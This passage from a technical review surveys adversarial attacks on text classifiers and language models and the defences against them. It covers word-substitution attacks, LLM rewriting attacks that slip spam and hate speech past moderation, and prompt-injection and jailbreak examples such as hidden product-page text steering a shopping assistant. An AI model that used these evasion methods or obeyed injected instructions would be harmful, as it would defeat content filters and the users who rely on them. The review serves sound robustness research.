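Here A(x) is the set of altered versions of the text x that the attacker may use, and y is the correct label. Finding the worst version requires attacking every training text again each time the model changes. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual shortcut, which is to attack an ordinary model once, add the altered texts to the training data and train again.

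Hauser and colleagues did this with TextFooler on AG's News. They collected 103,026 altered texts, and the procedure took 45 hours, compared with 19 minutes for ordinary training. TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 56.2%. On Yelp reviews, the same procedure raised the success rate from 90.5% to 95.1%. Generating fresh attacks throughout training worked better on AG's News, where it lowered the success rate to 34.5%, but it took 160 hours and reduced accuracy on unaltered texts by nearly two points.

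Training on one attack also protects a model less against others. Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a later variant of BERT, on DeepWordBug's misspellings. Its accuracy on short film reviews rose from 20.1% to 37.4% under DeepWordBug, but only from 17.8% to 22.4% under TextFooler.

Making random substitutions takes much less computation than running an attack. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) added four randomly altered copies of each IMDB review to the training data. This raised a convolutional network's accuracy under the genetic attack from 7.9% to 35.2%. The median review had 10³¹ permitted versions, so four copies covered very few of them.

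Hauser and colleagues chose their random substitutions more carefully. During training, they used gradients to find the most important 40% of the words in each text, leaving out stop words. They replaced each with a random neighbour from the counter-fitted embedding, favouring less similar neighbours because attacks do too. Training took five and a half hours and lowered TextFooler's success rate on AG's News to 52.4%, slightly below the rate after training on real TextFooler attacks collected in advance.

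### Merging synonyms and cleaning the input

The Synonym Encoding Method gives each cluster of synonyms a single embedding, so swapping "film" for "movie" or "picture" has no effect on the classifier. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) compared this method with other defences on a convolutional network for IMDB reviews. The method raised accuracy under the PWWS attack from 0.6% to 62.2%, counting only reviews that the network labelled correctly before the attack. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89.7% to 87.6%.

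Deciding where a cluster ends is difficult. Jia and colleagues tried putting two words in the same class whenever a chain of neighbours connected them. Of 50,000 words, 19,122 ended up in one class, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A usable encoder has to cut such chains somewhere, and an attacker can then look for synonyms on opposite sides of a cut. Even sensible clusters lose small differences in meaning that a classifier might need.

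Another approach undoes the attacker's swaps. In *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025) ran a modified TextFooler on IMDB reviews many times and recorded which swaps flipped the label. When a new review contains one of the recorded replacements, their defence puts the original word back. If several reversals are possible, it creates several versions of the review and takes a majority vote among them and the submitted text. If the vote is tied, the defence reverses the classifier's first answer.

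The defence seldom damages unaltered reviews, because harmful swaps tend to work in only one direction. Replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" can turn a positive label negative, but the reverse swap in a negative review doesn't necessarily make its label positive. With the defence, BERT was 91.9% accurate on unaltered reviews. On attacked reviews, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 97.4 out of 100 for TextFooler and 88.4 for PWWS.

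The defence reversed only 22.1% of the attackers' swaps, so undoing a few is apparently often enough. An older method that replaces rare words with common synonyms caught 68.9% but restored the exact original word less often. Enhos and colleagues built their dictionary from TextFooler's synonyms, which helps explain why the defence did best against that attack. The most harmful swaps differ between BERT and older networks, so each model needs its own dictionary.

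### Averaging over altered copies

Most attacks stop as soon as the label flips, so the altered text is often just past the classifier's decision boundary. A few more random changes may push it back.

Hauser and colleagues use this as the second step of their defence. They make eight copies of each incoming text and replace 40% of the words in each copy, apart from stop words, with random neighbours from the counter-fitted embedding. The classifier scores all eight copies, and the label with the highest total wins:

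ŷ = the label j with the largest Σᵢ lⱼ(sᵢ)

Here lⱼ(sᵢ) is the raw score for label j on copy i. The table shows BERT's accuracy on unaltered texts and TextFooler's success rate.

| Defence | AG's News: accuracy | AG's News: attack success | Yelp: accuracy | Yelp: attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94.6% | 85.0% | 97.3% | 90.5% |
| Augmented training | 94.8% | 52.4% | 97.1% | 29.8% |
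| Augmented training and summed outputs | 93.8% | 3.9% | 96.6% | 4.4% |
| Summed outputs only | 87.9% | 10.3% | 94.5% | 6.1% |

The full defence lowers accuracy by about 0.7 points on each dataset. Without the augmented training, summing the outputs lowers accuracy on AG's News by 6.7 points, because the classifier wasn't trained on texts with so many odd words. Each classification also takes eight runs of the model, and repeating it on the same text can give a different answer.

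These results somewhat overstate how well the defence works. Hauser and colleagues drew replacements from the same set of neighbours that TextFooler uses, and restricted PWWS and BERT-Attack to that set before testing them. They also applied the second step only to texts that had already fooled the classifier, and never attacked the whole system.

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) had already used a form of averaging called randomised smoothing to obtain a guarantee. Each word has a list of up to 100 related words, and the defender makes random copies of a text by drawing each word from its list. The prediction is the label that the classifier gives most often across the copies.

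Suppose an attacker swaps a word for a synonym. The defender then draws from the synonym's list instead, but the two lists have many words in common. Let qᵢ be the smallest overlap between the list for word i and the list for any of its synonyms, as a share of the list. However many words the attacker swaps, no label's share can change by more than

Q = 1 − q₁ · q₂ · … · q_L

where L is the number of words. The leading label could lose Q while the runner-up gains Q, so the answer is safe if the lead is greater than 2Q. In a text with two replaceable words and overlaps of 0.9 and 0.95, Q is 1 − 0.855 = 0.145. A label that wins 70% to 30% has a lead of 0.40, which is more than 0.29, so no permitted swap can change it. (The defender estimates the shares by sampling, so the guarantee holds at a chosen level of statistical confidence.)

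With this method, BERT correctly labelled 87.35% of IMDB reviews with a guarantee, while an ordinary BERT classifier got only 20.1% right under TextFooler. The results depended heavily on the length of the lists. On a convolutional network, lists of 20 words gave a guarantee for 65.6% of reviews and lists of 100 for 81.2%. With lists of 1,000, the copies differed so much from the original that accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 88% to 67.5%, and the guaranteed share fell to 65.1%. *SAFER* guaranteed only 24.9% of Amazon reviews.

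### Proving that no listed swap works

Interval bound propagation gives a guarantee without random copies. It replaces each number inside the network with a range that contains every value the attacker could produce. Jia and colleagues adapted it from image classifiers to text, as did *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019).

In an invented example, a classifier reads the two-word review "great film". Each word has an embedding of two numbers, and the attacker may replace each word with either of two synonyms.

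| Word | First number | Second number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| great | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| superb | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| terrific | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| film | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| movie | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| picture | 0.3 | 0.5 |

For each word, the classifier doubles the first number and subtracts the second. It adds the two results, subtracts 0.5, and labels the text positive if the total is above zero. "Great film" scores 1.8 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 1.4.

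The defender first finds the smallest and largest values in each column. For "great" and its synonyms, the first number ranges from 0.8 to 1.0 and the second from 0.1 to 0.4. For "film" and its synonyms, the first ranges from 0.1 to 0.3 and the second from 0.2 to 0.5.

The score is lowest when the first numbers are as small as possible and the second numbers as large as possible:

(2 × 0.8 − 0.4) + (2 × 0.1 − 0.5) − 0.5 = 0.4

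This is above zero, so none of the nine possible reviews can get a negative label. The defender has proved this without scoring any of them. For a linear layer with weights a and constant b, where ℓ and u hold the lower and upper ends of the input ranges, the general rule is:

lowest = μ − r and highest = μ + r

μ = ½ a · (ℓ + u) + b and r = ½ |a| · (u − ℓ)

In the example, μ is 1.1 and r is 0.7, so the score lies between 0.4 and 1.8. In a deeper network, this range becomes the input to the next layer.

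The bound is cautious because it is based on a word with the numbers 0.8 and 0.4, and no such word exists. The lowest score the attacker can reach is 0.9, with "superb movie". If the classifier subtracted 1.0 instead of 0.5, the lower bound would be −0.1 and the proof would fail, even though every real version would still score at least 0.4.

Jia and colleagues therefore trained their networks to keep the bounds tight, by minimising the ordinary loss plus the worst loss that the bounds allow. Their convolutional network was provably correct on 74.2% of IMDB reviews, whichever of the listed synonyms an attacker chose. Its accuracy under the genetic attack was 75.0%, so the proven figure was close to the true worst-case accuracy. Proofs for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while attacking the same reviews took over three hours. Accuracy on unaltered reviews was 81%, compared with 89% after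 ordinary training.

The guarantee covers only the swaps on the list. Jia and colleagues allowed at most eight neighbours per word from a counter-fitted embedding. A WordNet synonym missing from that list, a misspelling or an inserted word could still fool the network. Ye and colleagues suggested adding an "unknown word" symbol to every list, but called this naive.

A longer list of synonyms would cover more attacks, but it would also loosen the bounds and let in more bad synonyms. The list already contains some, and one altered review published by Jia and colleagues replaces "worst" with "toughest". Researchers dispute whether such swaps preserve meaning, and when they don't, a provably stable answer may be wrong.

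The method also scales poorly. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), the ranges grow exponentially with depth and become too loose to use on BERT. BERT also splits some words into pieces, but the method needs one embedding per word. Randomised smoothing avoids both problems because it only needs to run the model, but the same paper reports that *SAFER* reduced accuracy on unaltered texts from 96% to 82%.

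Recent work still uses the older networks. Bouri and colleagues' *S-GBT* trains convolutional and recurrent networks to respond smoothly to changes in the embeddings. If δ is the change in the input, their bound on the change in output i is:

|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ |δⱼ| |δₖ|

M limits how steeply the output can change, and T limits how quickly that steepness can change. Training makes both small. An earlier version, in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), limited only M.

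Bouri and colleagues report 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on Yahoo questions. This figure is the network's accuracy under particle swarm attack, not the share of questions on which it was proved robust. It counts only the questions the network answered correctly before the attack, which were 63.3% of the total. Over all questions, accuracy under attack is about 57%, compared with 49% for the earlier version. On IMDB reviews, the same calculation gives 73% for the new convolutional network and 76% for the old one.

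### Detecting altered text

A detector tries to flag altered texts without changing the classifier. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2026) hides the 20 most important words in a text one at a time and measures how far the embedding of the whole text moves. The embedding moved about twice as far for altered texts as for unaltered ones. A small recurrent network learns to tell the two patterns of movement apart.

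They tested the detector on two models, three datasets and three attacks. When it used gradients to rank the words, its accuracy ranged from 75.5% to 96.8% and averaged about 88%. If one text in 100 were altered, a detector with 88% accuracy on both altered and unaltered texts would be right in only about 7% of its warnings. False alarms matter in systems like the one in *RedHerring Attack* (2025), where a human moderator checks every flagged text.

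The detector performed well on most unfamiliar datasets and attacks. The main exception was a version trained only on DeepWordBug's misspellings, whose F1 score fell from 0.94 to 0.65 on BERT-Attack's whole-word swaps. The detector also needs the classifier's gradients and labelled attacks.

*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) detects word substitutions using ELECTRA, a language model trained partly to spot words that another model had replaced. ELECTRA picks out the words most likely to be replacements, and the detector hides them and measures how much the classifier's confidence changes. This takes two queries to the classifier per text, whereas some earlier detectors need one for every word. Zhu and colleagues argue that defenders can't reliably rank words by importance, because the attacker ranked them using the correct label and the defender sees only the wrong one.

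### Attackers who know about the defence

In many of these tests, researchers attack the undefended classifier, save the texts that fool it, and count how many the defence corrects or flags. Hauser and colleagues tested their summed outputs this way, as did Enhos and colleagues with their dictionary and Tuck and Verma with their detector. These tests show whether attacks on the undefended classifier also work on the defended one, but a real attacker can attack the defended classifier directly.

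An attacker can adapt to a detector by discarding any edit that gets flagged, and to averaging by running the search on the averaged answers. Hauser and colleagues expect the second to be difficult because random answers make it harder to tell which words matter, but they leave the question open. The attacker could send each text several times and average the results, though this takes more queries. Adapting the search doesn't defeat a proof, because the proof covers every combination of the listed swaps.

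Raina and colleagues show how misleading a test can be when the attacker doesn't adapt. A classifier turns its raw scores l into probabilities with the formula

P(c) = exp(l_c / T) / Σᵢ exp(lᵢ / T)

where the temperature T is normally 1. Lowering T makes the classifier more confident without changing any of its answers. Suppose "positive" leads "negative" by 2 points, and deleting a word cuts the lead to 1. At T = 1, the probability of "positive" falls from 0.88 to 0.73. At T = 0.1, it falls from almost exactly 1 to 0.99995, and a score-based attack has very little to go on.

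Raina and colleagues made DeBERTa overconfident in this way, and its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 54.4%. They then let the attacker use the raw scores and some labelled texts to make a copy of the model that corrected for the temperature. The attacker searched for edits on this copy and used them on the original model, whose accuracy fell back to 17.8%.

The same thing can happen by accident. One adversarial training method that rescales gradients unintentionally made the model almost certain of every answer. It appeared to raise accuracy under TextFooler to 56.5%, but accuracy against the adapted attacker was only 18.4%. Raina and colleagues also found that raising the temperature during training produced a real improvement. It raised accuracy against the adapted attacker from 18.8% to 26.8% and lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by one point.

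## 2021–2026: word-level attacks on large language models

Developers turn BERT into a classifier by training it on thousands of labelled texts. A large language model such as GPT-4o can do the same job from a written instruction, called a prompt. For example, the user asks whether a review is positive or negative, adds the review, and reads the label in the model's reply.

An attack is harder to run without the model's probabilities, and commercial services usually return only the generated text, as Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) point out in *Confidence Elicitation*. Its success is also harder to measure, because the model normally picks each word at random from the likely ones, so the answer may vary between calls. If a model mislabels a review 5% of the time by chance, an attacker who tries 50 harmless edits has a 92% chance of seeing at least one wrong label and could mistake it for a successful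 attack. Formento and colleagues avoid most of this problem by setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness, close to zero.

Free-text answers are also harder to score, because the model may add an explanation or give no usable label, and researchers have to decide how to count such answers. The input has two parts, the instruction and the text to be labelled, and an attacker can edit either.

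### AdvGLUE

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced AdvGLUE, a fixed collection of altered texts that lets researchers test any model without running an attack themselves. Its five tasks come from GLUE, a standard set of language tests. They are sentiment analysis, detecting duplicate questions and three other tasks that use sentence pairs.

Wang and colleagues ran attacks such as TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger on BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models. They kept only the texts that fooled all three, and removed word-level edits that changed more than 15% of the words. Five crowdworkers then labelled each remaining text, which stayed in if at least four chose the original label. Including distracting additions and human-written sentences, the test set had 4,978 items from 14 attack methods.

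Few of the automatic edits passed the filtering. On short film reviews, it cut TextFooler's success rate from 95.4% to 9.0% and BERT-Attack's from 39.8% to 4.0%. Wang and colleagues say that around 90% of the examples changed the meaning or misled people, but their own breakdown attributes fewer of the failures to these causes. Between 60% and 80% of the examples failed the automatic checks on transfer and the share of words changed, so no crowdworker judged them. Of the rest, 30–40% failed because the crowdworkers disagreed and 20–30% because they agreed on a different label.

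The large version of BERT averaged 85.8 out of 100 on the ordinary GLUE tests and 33.7 on AdvGLUE, which is worse than guessing. DeBERTa, the best model tested, fell from 92.7 to 60.9. Every automatic edit in AdvGLUE had been selected for fooling BERT and RoBERTa, which helps explain BERT's low score.

AdvGLUE measures transfer to a newer model, meaning whether edits that fooled BERT and RoBERTa also fool the newer one. The test includes no search for the newer model's own weaknesses, so a good score is only weak evidence that the model is robust.

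### PromptBench and edits to the instruction

In *PromptRobust* (2023), Zhu, Wang and colleagues edited the instruction and left the texts unchanged. They first called their benchmark PromptBench, the name used in *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024). The name *PromptBench* (2023) now refers to a software library for testing language models, including how they respond to altered prompts.

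One instruction often serves for thousands of texts, so a single bad edit can cause many errors. The attacker looks for the edit δ that does the most damage across a whole dataset:

max over δ in C of Σ L(f([P + δ, x]), y)

Here P is the instruction, x is a text, y is its correct answer, f is the model, L is the loss and C is the set of permitted edits. The sum runs over all the texts, so trying each candidate edit takes a lot of computation.

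Zhu and colleagues adapted seven attacks and produced 4,788 altered prompts for 13 datasets, covering tasks from sentiment to translation and mathematics. They measured damage as a relative fall in performance:

drop = 1 − (score with the altered prompt) / (score with the original prompt)

A model that goes from 90% accuracy to 60% has a drop of 0.33, or 33%.

| Edit to the instruction | Average drop |
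| --- | --- |
| BERT-Attack | 33% |
| TextFooler | 31% |
| Wording translated from another language | 22% |
| TextBugger | 21% |
| DeepWordBug | 17% |
| Random strings added at the end | 12% |
| Irrelevant true statements added at the end | 11% |

(The paper's introduction gives 39% for word-level attacks, which doesn't match these results.)

The differences between models were larger. The average drop was 69% for Vicuna, 51% for Llama 2, 18% for ChatGPT and 8% for both GPT-4 and UL2, an open model from Google. But attacking GPT-4 was too expensive, so Zhu and colleagues tested it only with prompts made to fool ChatGPT. Such prompts transferred poorly to other models. Those made with BERT-Attack caused a drop of only 5% in T5 and 8% in UL2. GPT-4's small drop may therefore reflect poor transfer more than robustness, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge.

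Some of the damage may also come from replies in the wrong format, since anything other than the correct label counts as an error in the classification tasks. Adding three solved examples to the prompt reduced the average drop from about 33% to 21%, perhaps partly because the examples show the model what an answer should look like.

Zhu and colleagues wanted to imitate users who make typing errors or choose odd words, and say they did not mean to simulate a real attacker. A spammer controls the message but normally has no access to the filter's instruction, so the useful attacks for a spammer are still those that edit the message.

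### Asking the model how confident it is

Formento and colleagues found a partial replacement for the missing probabilities: they ask the model for its confidence. Their attack, CEAttack, prompts the model for several guesses at the label, 20 of them for film reviews and news items. A further prompt asks it to rate each guess from "highest" to "lowest" confidence. The ratings are worth 5 points down to 1, and the attack adds up the points for each label. The estimated probability of label c is

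μ_c = α_c / Σⱼ αⱼ

where α_c is the label's total, including a small starting value. If "positive" has 80 points and "negative" 20, the estimate for "positive" is 0.8.

The rest is a simple greedy search. The attacker chooses up to five words at random and tries synonyms for each one from a counter-fitted embedding. The attacker keeps a swap if it lowers the estimate for the current label and leaves the sentence similar enough to the original.

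Formento and colleagues tested CEAttack on two small open models, using about 500 texts per dataset. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that need some reasoning. SSPAttack and TextHoaxer are earlier label-only attacks.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy before attack | CEAttack success | SSPAttack success | TextHoaxer success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, short film reviews | 90.6% | 19.7% | 9.7% | 8.4% |
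| Llama 3 8B, AG's News | 61.6% | 30.7% | 26.7% | 19.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, StrategyQA | 60.2% | 45.7% | 29.7% | 24.7% |
| Mistral 7B, short film reviews | 87.9% | 17.9% | 14.1% | 16.1% |
| Mistral 7B, AG's News | 66.0% | 38.3% | 20.0% | 26.4% |
| Mistral 7B, StrategyQA | 59.9% | 39.3% | 31.0% | 26.2% |

CEAttack outperformed the other attacks in every comparison. Against Llama 3 on film reviews, it also needed an average of 26 queries per successful attack, compared with 83 for SSPAttack and 171 for TextHoaxer. The models' estimated confidence differed from their real accuracy by an average of 5 to 15 percentage points, which was evidently close enough to guide a search.

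The success rates were highest on StrategyQA, where the models were right only 60% of the time on questions with two possible answers. Many of their correct answers there were probably close to guesses, which are easy to change. On film reviews, which the models handled well, at least four attacks in five failed. For comparison, Enhos and colleagues used swaps collected in advance to attack trained sentiment classifiers whose probabilities they could see, and succeeded 99.7% of the time with about 27 queries. Their attack could try up to 30 substitutions, though, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of prompting.

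CEAttack can also make text hard to understand, as earlier synonym attacks did. For example, it changed a film review's phrase "a refreshingly serious look at young women" to "a blithely serious heed at young women", and Llama 3 changed its label from positive to negative.

An attacker can use this method only if the service reports its confidence. Formento and colleagues expect more services to do so, because confidence estimates help users decide when to trust an answer, for instance in medicine.

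### StaDec and DyDec

A language model can also write the edits itself. PromptAttack, an earlier method that *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* describes, gives a model a text, a goal and some guidance, and asks for an altered version that will fool that same model. The method works badly on newer models. Formento and colleagues tried its word-substitution version on Llama 3 and Mistral, and its success rate never exceeded 4%. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) tried a stronger version on GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, and its success rate was at most 1.2%.

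Sultana and colleagues added feedback. Their Dynamic Deceptor, or DyDec, gives separate roles to several copies of a language model:

1. The target labels the original text. The attack continues only if the label is correct.
2. One copy explains what probably led to that label.
3. Another turns the explanation into instructions for changing the text.
4. Another rewrites the text.
5. Another scores how similar the new version is to the original.
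6. The target labels the new version. If the label is still correct, or the similarity is too low, the process repeats with this feedback, for up to eight rounds.

The Static Deceptor (StaDec) drops the second and third steps. The rewriting model simply receives feedback on whether its last attempt worked. StaDec cost $0.015 per text with GPT-4o, compared with $0.070 for DyDec. Both attacks can restructure whole sentences, so they are not limited to word substitution.

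The tests used only harmful texts, which the attacker wanted the model to label as harmless. The table gives success rates on texts that the model had labelled correctly. "Injection" is CombinedAttack, which inserts instructions telling the model what to answer.

| Task | GPT-4o: DyDec | GPT-4o: StaDec | GPT-4o: injection | Llama 3: DyDec | Llama 3: StaDec | Llama 3: injection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
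| SMS spam | 51.5% | 25.3% | 0.0% | 63.5% | 74.0% | 38.1% |
| Other spam | 47.4% | 44.1% | 0.7% | 61.3% | 75.4% | 67.3% |
| Hate speech | 96.8% | 92.0% | 2.2% | 98.9% | 89.7% | 100.0% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 86.0% | 60.0% | 44.0% |
| Fake news | 65.5% | 63.1% | 5.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

These rates are much higher than CEAttack's, but a language model judged whether the meaning had survived, and it made serious mistakes. When Sultana and colleagues read the results, they found that hateful and toxic texts had become less aggressive. Spam often had placeholders instead of links and phone numbers. Some of the fake news contained newly invented scenarios but still got high similarity scores. With Llama 3, many of StaDec's versions were just short fragments of the original.

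If a rewrite removes the abuse from a comment, the model is right to stop labeling it toxic. Such cases may account for part of the high success rate on hate speech. DyDec's successful texts also transferred to other classifiers 68% to 100% of the time. Sultana and colleagues take this as a sign of a strong attack, but the same result would be expected if the texts were no longer hateful. Human labels on the rewritten texts would help separate the two explanations.

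Sultana and colleagues accept that the similarity checker can fail and recommend human oversight. For spam, they argue that a real attacker could put the links back by hand. The messages with restored links would need a new test, because a link may reveal that a message is spam.

### What a 0% success rate shows

By contrast, *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* reports that no attack could fool two of the three models it tested. It used the PromptBench library to test BERT, RoBERTa and Flan-T5, an instruction-following model. All three have between 110 and 250 million parameters, far fewer than Llama 3 70B, although the paper calls them large language models. TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 48% to 3%, but it never fooled Flan-T5, and BERT-Attack never fooled RoBERTa. The paper concludes that Flan-T5 and RoBERTa are remarkably resilient.

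BERT had to label short film reviews as positive or negative, so random guessing would score about 50%. The BERT classifiers that Jin and colleagues and Garg and Ramakrishnan attacked labelled 85% to 86% of such reviews correctly. The paper used the standard pretrained BERT, and its 48% accuracy suggests that it had not been trained for sentiment. If so, its 48 correct answers out of 100 were mostly luck. TextFooler changed 45 of them, which shows that the answers were unstable but is weak evidence about a BERT that can do the task. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports a more informative result, in which TextFooler lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy from 78% to 26%, a success rate of 67%.

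The 0% success rate against RoBERTa comes from only seven attempts, because RoBERTa got 13 of the 20 test texts wrong before any attack. If the true success rate were 35%, the chance of seven failures in a row would be 0.65⁷, or about 5%, so the test can't confidently rule out a success rate of up to 35%. The paper's summary gives RoBERTa's starting accuracy as 20%, but the detailed results give 35%. If 20% is correct, there were only four attempts, and the limit rises to about 53%.

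A broken model could produce the same zero. For example, a classifier that answers "negative" to everything never changes its answer, so no attack can succeed, and its accuracy equals the share of negative texts. Flan-T5 also started at 35% accuracy. Low accuracy combined with perfect robustness is a reason to check the individual answers before concluding that the model is robust.

The comparison between models has another weakness, because the paper assigns RoBERTa to question answering and BERT to sentiment. The paper also treats the 240 queries per attack on RoBERTa as computation that a good defence requires, but the attacker makes those queries. Failed attacks tend to use more queries because they run through the whole list of words before stopping.

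Other results contradict the zero success rate. In *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models*, Vitorino, Maia and Praça (2024) ran BERT-Attack on models trained to classify film reviews. It fooled RoBERTa 80% of the time and BERT 100% of the time. All 15 of their success rates are multiples of 10%, so they may have used very few texts too. But TextFooler also fooled RoBERTa on almost all of the 170 reviews in Mozes and colleagues' test.

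### Tests published in 2026

Studies from 2026 targeted larger models, though often not recent ones. Guo and colleagues attacked six models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4o. Liang and colleagues attacked Gemma 3 and a small version of Qwen2.5. They found Qwen2.5 highly vulnerable when it was only prompted and more robust after training on the task. This fits the StrategyQA results, where the models least confident on the task were the easiest to fool.

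*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) used GPT-4o to judge the quality of long answers. TextFooler's edits reduced GPT-4o's performance by only about 2.6%, and misspellings reduced it more. The paper counted an attack as successful when it changed the prediction of ModernBERT, a much smaller model. TextFooler did this on 15.6% of the test items. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) replaced random words with WordNet synonyms and tested GPT-2 and versions of Qwen2.5 with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Random replacement tests how a model handles ordinary noise, not how it handles an attacker who chooses the most damaging edits.

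GPT-4o came out in 2024 and Gemma 3 in 2025. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable, so these success rates can't be assumed to apply to them.

### From a wrong label to a chosen output

Attackers can seek more than an error from a model that writes free text, because it can produce almost anything. The most they can do to a two-label classifier is make it pick the wrong label. The attack in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) is close to the older ones, since it keeps the meaning of the input and aims for a false answer. Other attackers seek a particular response, including one that the model was trained to refuse.

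Zou and colleagues (2023) searched for a string of tokens, the words and word pieces that a model reads, that would make a target response more likely when added to a request. Formento and colleagues group this attack with HotFlip as one that uses gradients to choose tokens, and note that such methods tend to produce unnatural text with little meaning. Unnatural text matters less here than in a synonym attack, because the attacker makes the request and no human reader has to find the added string convincing.

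Researchers use three terms for these attacks, and they differ in what the attacker is trying to change:

| Attack | What the attacker does | What counts as success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perturbation | Edits the input while the correct answer stays the same | The model gives a wrong answer |
| Prompt injection | Puts instructions into material that the model reads for someone else | The model follows them instead of its user |
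| Jailbreak | Words a request so as to get around the model's training | The model produces output it was trained to refuse |

A spammer who rewords an offer until a model that filters email accepts it is using a perturbation. Adding a line that tells the model how to classify the message is prompt injection. A user who gets the same model to write malicious software that it would normally refuse to write has jailbroken it.

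The categories can overlap, since an attacker may inject an instruction to produce forbidden output. Authors also don't always use the terms the same way. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) argues that researchers should study such attacks together because many share a structure and exploit similar weaknesses.

The difference between injection and perturbation matters for defense, however. In Sultana and colleagues' tests, a language model asked to spot attacks caught every successful injection and raised no false alarms on the unaltered texts, but it missed at least 92% of the texts that DyDec and StaDec had rewritten. GPT-4o resisted injection far better than Llama 3 did, which Sultana and colleagues attribute to training that ranks the developer's instructions above anything in the user's text. That training can't help against a reworded message,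 because the message contains no instruction to ignore.

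## 2019–2026: how surveys classify attacks on language models

In April 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed attacks on language models and found mostly edits that made a classifier, translation system or question-answering system give a wrong answer. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 932 papers on attacks, all from 2023 or later. Most of the attacks in those papers are jailbreaks.

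### Access, size of edit and components

Zhang and colleagues sort attacks in five ways: by what the attacker can see of the model, by task, by whether the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, by the size of the unit changed (such as a character, word or sentence), and by type of network. They divide attacks mainly by access. They split white-box attacks into seven groups, three of which are named after attacks on images, such as the fast gradient sign method. Their black-box groups include "concatenation" attacks such as Jia and Liang's, which add a sentence, and "edit" attacks such as DeepWordBug and TextBugger, which change existing letters or words. The white-box groups thus mostly describe how the attacker searches, while the black-box groups describe what happens to the text.

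Roth and colleagues object that sorting whole attacks into categories exaggerates the differences between them. Many attacks differ in only one component, so a trivial change can move an attack into another category. For example, if TextBugger used only its whole-word swaps, it would become a word-level attack, even though its search would be the same.

They therefore sort the components, and one attack can appear in several places. The genetic attack of 2018 appears under both embeddings and language models because it takes substitutes from an embedding and ranks them with a language model. Their table lists eleven papers under importance ranking and one under particle swarm search. The survey covers only attacks that modify individual words, characters or phrases, so it leaves out attacks that rewrite whole sentences, such as StyleAdv.

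*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) concentrates on defences and divides most of them into three families. The largest is adversarial training. The second, perturbation control, includes finding and correcting the attacker's edits, as Enhos and colleagues later did with their dictionary of harmful swaps. The third, certification, guarantees that no permitted edit can change the model's answer, as in Jia and colleagues' work with interval bounds.

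Goyal and colleagues sort attacks into character-level, word-level, sentence-level and multi-level, but these categories overlap. They list TextBugger under both character-level and multi-level attacks, because it can change single letters or whole words. They list HotFlip under multi-level attacks, although they call it a character-level attack in the same passage.

Surveys still commonly sort attacks by the size of the edit. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Large Language Models*, use the same levels for attacks on the newer models, as do Shaw, Ansari and Ekin (2025) in *Adversarial natural language processing*. To illustrate a word-level attack, Shaw, Ansari and Ekin change "The product is excellent" to "The product is terrible", and they say that such attacks leave the overall meaning unchanged. This is not an adversarial example, because a sentiment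 classifier should change its answer when the sentiment changes.

### From wrong answers to broken rules

In *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks*, Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues (2023) sort attacks by whether they target text-only models, multimodal models (which also accept images or other inputs), or larger systems in which a language model works with tools or other models. They also consider the attacker's goal, which may be to make the output worse, break the model's safety rules or control what it writes. In one of their examples, a seller hides text in a product page so that a customer's AI shopping assistant recommends the product.

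Shayegani and colleagues give about 16 pages of their survey to jailbreaks and prompt injection, and about one to earlier attacks on language-processing systems. They explain that the earlier attacks mostly targeted classifiers, whereas their survey focuses on models that generate text and have had safety training.

Safety training changes what counts as a successful attack. A jailbreak can succeed by getting a correct answer, if the question is one that the model should have refused. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, define success as:

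Judge(M(T(P)), P) = true

Here P is a harmful request that the model M would normally refuse, and T is the attacker's rewriting of it. The judge, which may be a person or a program, decides whether the response does what the original request asked for. ("SoK" stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey in computer security.)

This definition has no similarity threshold, unlike the definition of an adversarial example that Jin and colleagues used for TextFooler. The attacker can rewrite the request beyond recognition, provided the response still serves the request's purpose. The long dispute over whether synonym swaps preserve meaning therefore matters much less for jailbreaks, while the judge's accuracy matters more.

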